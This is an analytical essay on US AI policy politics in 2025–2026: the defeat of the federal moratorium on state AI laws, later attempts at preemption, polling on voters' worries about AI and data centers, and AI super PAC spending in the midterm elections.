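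Many Republicans opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The critics included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, argued that the Senate's wording would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's safety online. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

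According to The Markup (2025), the Republican opponents argued that the moratorium would let deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos that impersonate real people) spread, endanger jobs and infringe the rights of state governments. Cantwell's reasons were similar. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she mentioned state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

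None of these reasons is about biological weapons or loss of control. The vote left states free to regulate frontier models, though senators mostly wanted to protect states' power to regulate other things.

Republicans also opposed the moratorium less firmly than the margin suggests. They had put it in the bill, so some of the 99 senators must have changed sides once it was clearly going to lose. The 17 governors' position is better evidence because they took it before anyone knew the result and against the advice of a Republican White House.

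### Later attempts to override state laws

The administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding or blocking them through federal action. In November 2025 Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. But on 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

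Nine days later Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so officials have to work indirectly. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* described an earlier draft of the order, under which the Commerce Department would identify state laws to challenge and a Justice Department task force would challenge them in court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal standard for what developers must disclose about their models, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws on deception.

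The order added lawsuits to the methods in July's AI Action Plan. The plan had proposed limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome rules and had suggested that the FCC might override some state laws. Bullock had welcomed the plan's wording on funding as a wise retreat from the moratorium.

The Justice Department has also supported a private lawsuit against a state. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, and set a $500,000 penalty for each violation. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 and that the department filed in support of the company. In September a judge refused to block the law while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.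 The company has appealed.

The ruling therefore does little to settle how much power states have over AI. The case put the administration in a politically awkward position, because Republicans had cited deepfakes as a reason to leave state laws alone.

The White House has also pressed Republicans in the states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists direct political pressure on allies in Florida and Utah among the White House's main tactics. The use of this pressure suggests that not all Republican state politicians already agreed with the White House.

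On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI legislation and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. The framework would shield developers from lawsuits, override state laws on their liability and avoid creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). That autumn, Vance and Sacks argued that liability law could restrain developers. The framework is hard to reconcile with that argument, because most American product liability law is state law and a broad shield would weaken the tool they prefer.

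Members of Congress have written their own versions. Blackburn's bill covers consumer safety, protections for children, online platform liability and intellectual property. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing their power to deal with AI's worst effects.

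A Senate draft went much further in September. It would override state laws, but it would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Biden's order had given officials no power to block a model.

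That same week, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to the lack of consensus and Trump's opposition. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December.

Preemption matters so much to safety advocates because they have won binding rules only in the states. California passed SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the New York law, told Tech Brew (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025) that he did not want a patchwork of state laws in the long run either, but that states should act if Congress was not solving the problem.

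His argument implies that the content of a federal law matters more than whether it overrides the states. A moratorium with no federal rules in its place would wipe out the advocates' main legal gains. The September draft might justify giving up the two state laws on transparency and safety plans, because a federal power to stop a dangerous release would probably protect the public better.

### What voters are worried about

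National polls suggest that worry about AI extends well beyond Democrats. A CNN poll in September 2026 found that more than 75% of Americans had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building data centers in their community. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites both results.

These majorities are too large to consist only of Democrats and independents. Suppose Republicans and people who lean Republican are 45% of adults. For 75% of all adults to be worried about AI, about 44% of that group would have to be worried, even if everyone else was. If a more realistic 85% of the others were worried, the Republican figure would have to be about 63%.

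The same arithmetic gives a weaker result for data centers. Even if everyone else opposed having one nearby, a third of Republicans would have to oppose it too to produce the national total. National totals cannot measure the gap between the parties on either question, and it could be wide. But they do show that a substantial share of Republican voters are not relaxed about AI.

People who worry about AI do not necessarily support the advocates' programme. Someone may dislike AI because of electricity bills, lost jobs or fake videos and have no opinion on whether the government should test models before release. People who support "regulation" may favour rules that advocates would find useless, and their support does not show how much speed or economic growth they would give up for safety.

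The public and Anthropic, the lab associated with AI safety, want nearly opposite things on data centers. In 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI, which would require a lot of construction in local communities. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A campaign to stop data centers might slow AI down, which would please advocates who want a pause, but it would not produce any safety tests.

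Data centers also divide the parties in Congress much more clearly than AI policy in general. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster). Rouhandeh reports that the ratings were largely mixed across party lines, except on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The ratings are one magazine's judgement of each member's record, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

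*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was also rarely the main issue of the campaign. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone as of July. A majority that cares only mildly about AI rules gives legislators little reason to defy a president or a wealthy industry.

### Campaign money in the midterms

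Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

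The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm. A spokesman said the company had restricted the gift to educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But a gift that pays for education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither planned to rely on a single party. They also disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some guardrails, and they partly agree on protecting children online.

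By late June, the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and the industry side $22 million, according to a count by Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). More than half of the safety money went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to see what the industry network gained in policy from Bores's defeat.

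Leading the Future then became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although its network held $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) linked AI groups' change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The table shows some of the main contests. The spending figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. A dash means they list no significant spending by that side.

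| Contest | Industry side | Safety side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher (D) |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |
| Florida 25th | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
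| Montana 1st | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.51 million for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $0.61 million against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $0.96 million for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |

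The Florida race is the clearest exception to party lines, since the industry spent money to help the Democrat and the safety network spent money to help the Republican. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, a separate group that describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, funded the spending against Buckhout.

In the South Carolina Senate race, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and made the industry's support a liability. But Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living, healthcare and ending a war, so the result cannot be attributed to AI alone.

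Public First overstated the case when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Six of the seven Republicans in the table's general election contests lost, including two whom the safety network had supported. Mike Rogers, who had said that AI development must slow down, lost in Michigan. Collins, who had helped to remove the moratorium, lost in Maine. A national swing to the Democrats explains this pattern better than the candidates' views on AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger about data centers contributed to that swing. This is plausible, but voting out of anger about data centers is different from voting for safety testing.

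Leading the Future's victories are also hard to interpret, because it put most of its roughly $10 million of general election spending into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. White argues that industry PACs do this to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their apparent success rate. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network still has just over $20 million, and a legislator who might face its spending in a primary may care more about that money than about the network's record.

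The attack spending is the best evidence for the charge of Democratic alignment. Rouhandeh found that by late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. These totals evidently leave out the New York primary, because the $11 million the sceptics spent supporting candidates is less than Public First spent on Bores alone. Including the primary would show far more safety money going to a Democrat, though to help defeat another Democrat.

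However, the sceptics were not all safety advocates, and their main target was Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor. A group that attacks data center supporters will find more of them among Republicans, even if it has no loyalty to the Democrats.

Some of the money also went toward disputes among Republicans. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where politicians were fighting over state AI rules.

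### How far Republicans follow the White House

Republican legislators have agreed with the White House most on data centers and least on state laws. Their leaders in Congress want a national standard but have not passed one, even with control of both chambers. Blackburn and the governors resisted the moratorium, Obernolte wrote his draft with a Democrat, and Senator Budd asked the White House to let the federal testing center publish again. These Republicans had different reasons, and few of them were talking about catastrophic risk, so they do not form a safety faction.

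Republican voters seem to disagree with the White House more than Republican legislators do, at least on whether to worry about AI and where to build data centers. Trump can fairly respond that they voted for a platform that included a promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. But the platform did not include a promise to stop states from regulating AI, or any objection to testing models for weapons-related abilities.

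So the charge explains personnel decisions much better than policy. It accounts for why Trump did not keep Biden's appointees or feel he owed Amodei anything, but not for why his own party kept refusing to override state laws or why he adopted some of the advocates' testing agenda himself.

The dispute could still become more partisan. Trump's attacks on Anthropic as a left-wing company make this more likely, and Basu found that people inside AI labs were worried about it. In Kansas, a conservative group's advertisement promoted AI and warned that the left-wing politicians Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Republican voters who see enough of these messages may start to treat AI rules as a left-wing cause. Democrats also have an incentive to make AI a party issue, because "Data Center Darline" was part of a winning campaign in a state that usually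 elects Republicans.

But there is also pressure against a party split. Husted became more critical of data centers as voters turned against them, and sponsored a bill to keep their electricity costs from falling on households and small businesses. Safety donors are still spending money to elect Republicans. Politicians are clearly treating AI as a more partisan issue than they did in 2025, but it is much less clear that voters have followed them. Settling that would require polling members of each party on the same question over several years.

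Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so Republicans will need their votes to override state laws. Jung argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and the election has made that harder to avoid. The obvious bargain is the one in the September draft, which combines a national standard for the industry with binding duties for developers. Trump would have to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. If he vetoed it and most Republicans supported the veto, AI safety would become much more of a party issue than it was when 99 senators voted together.
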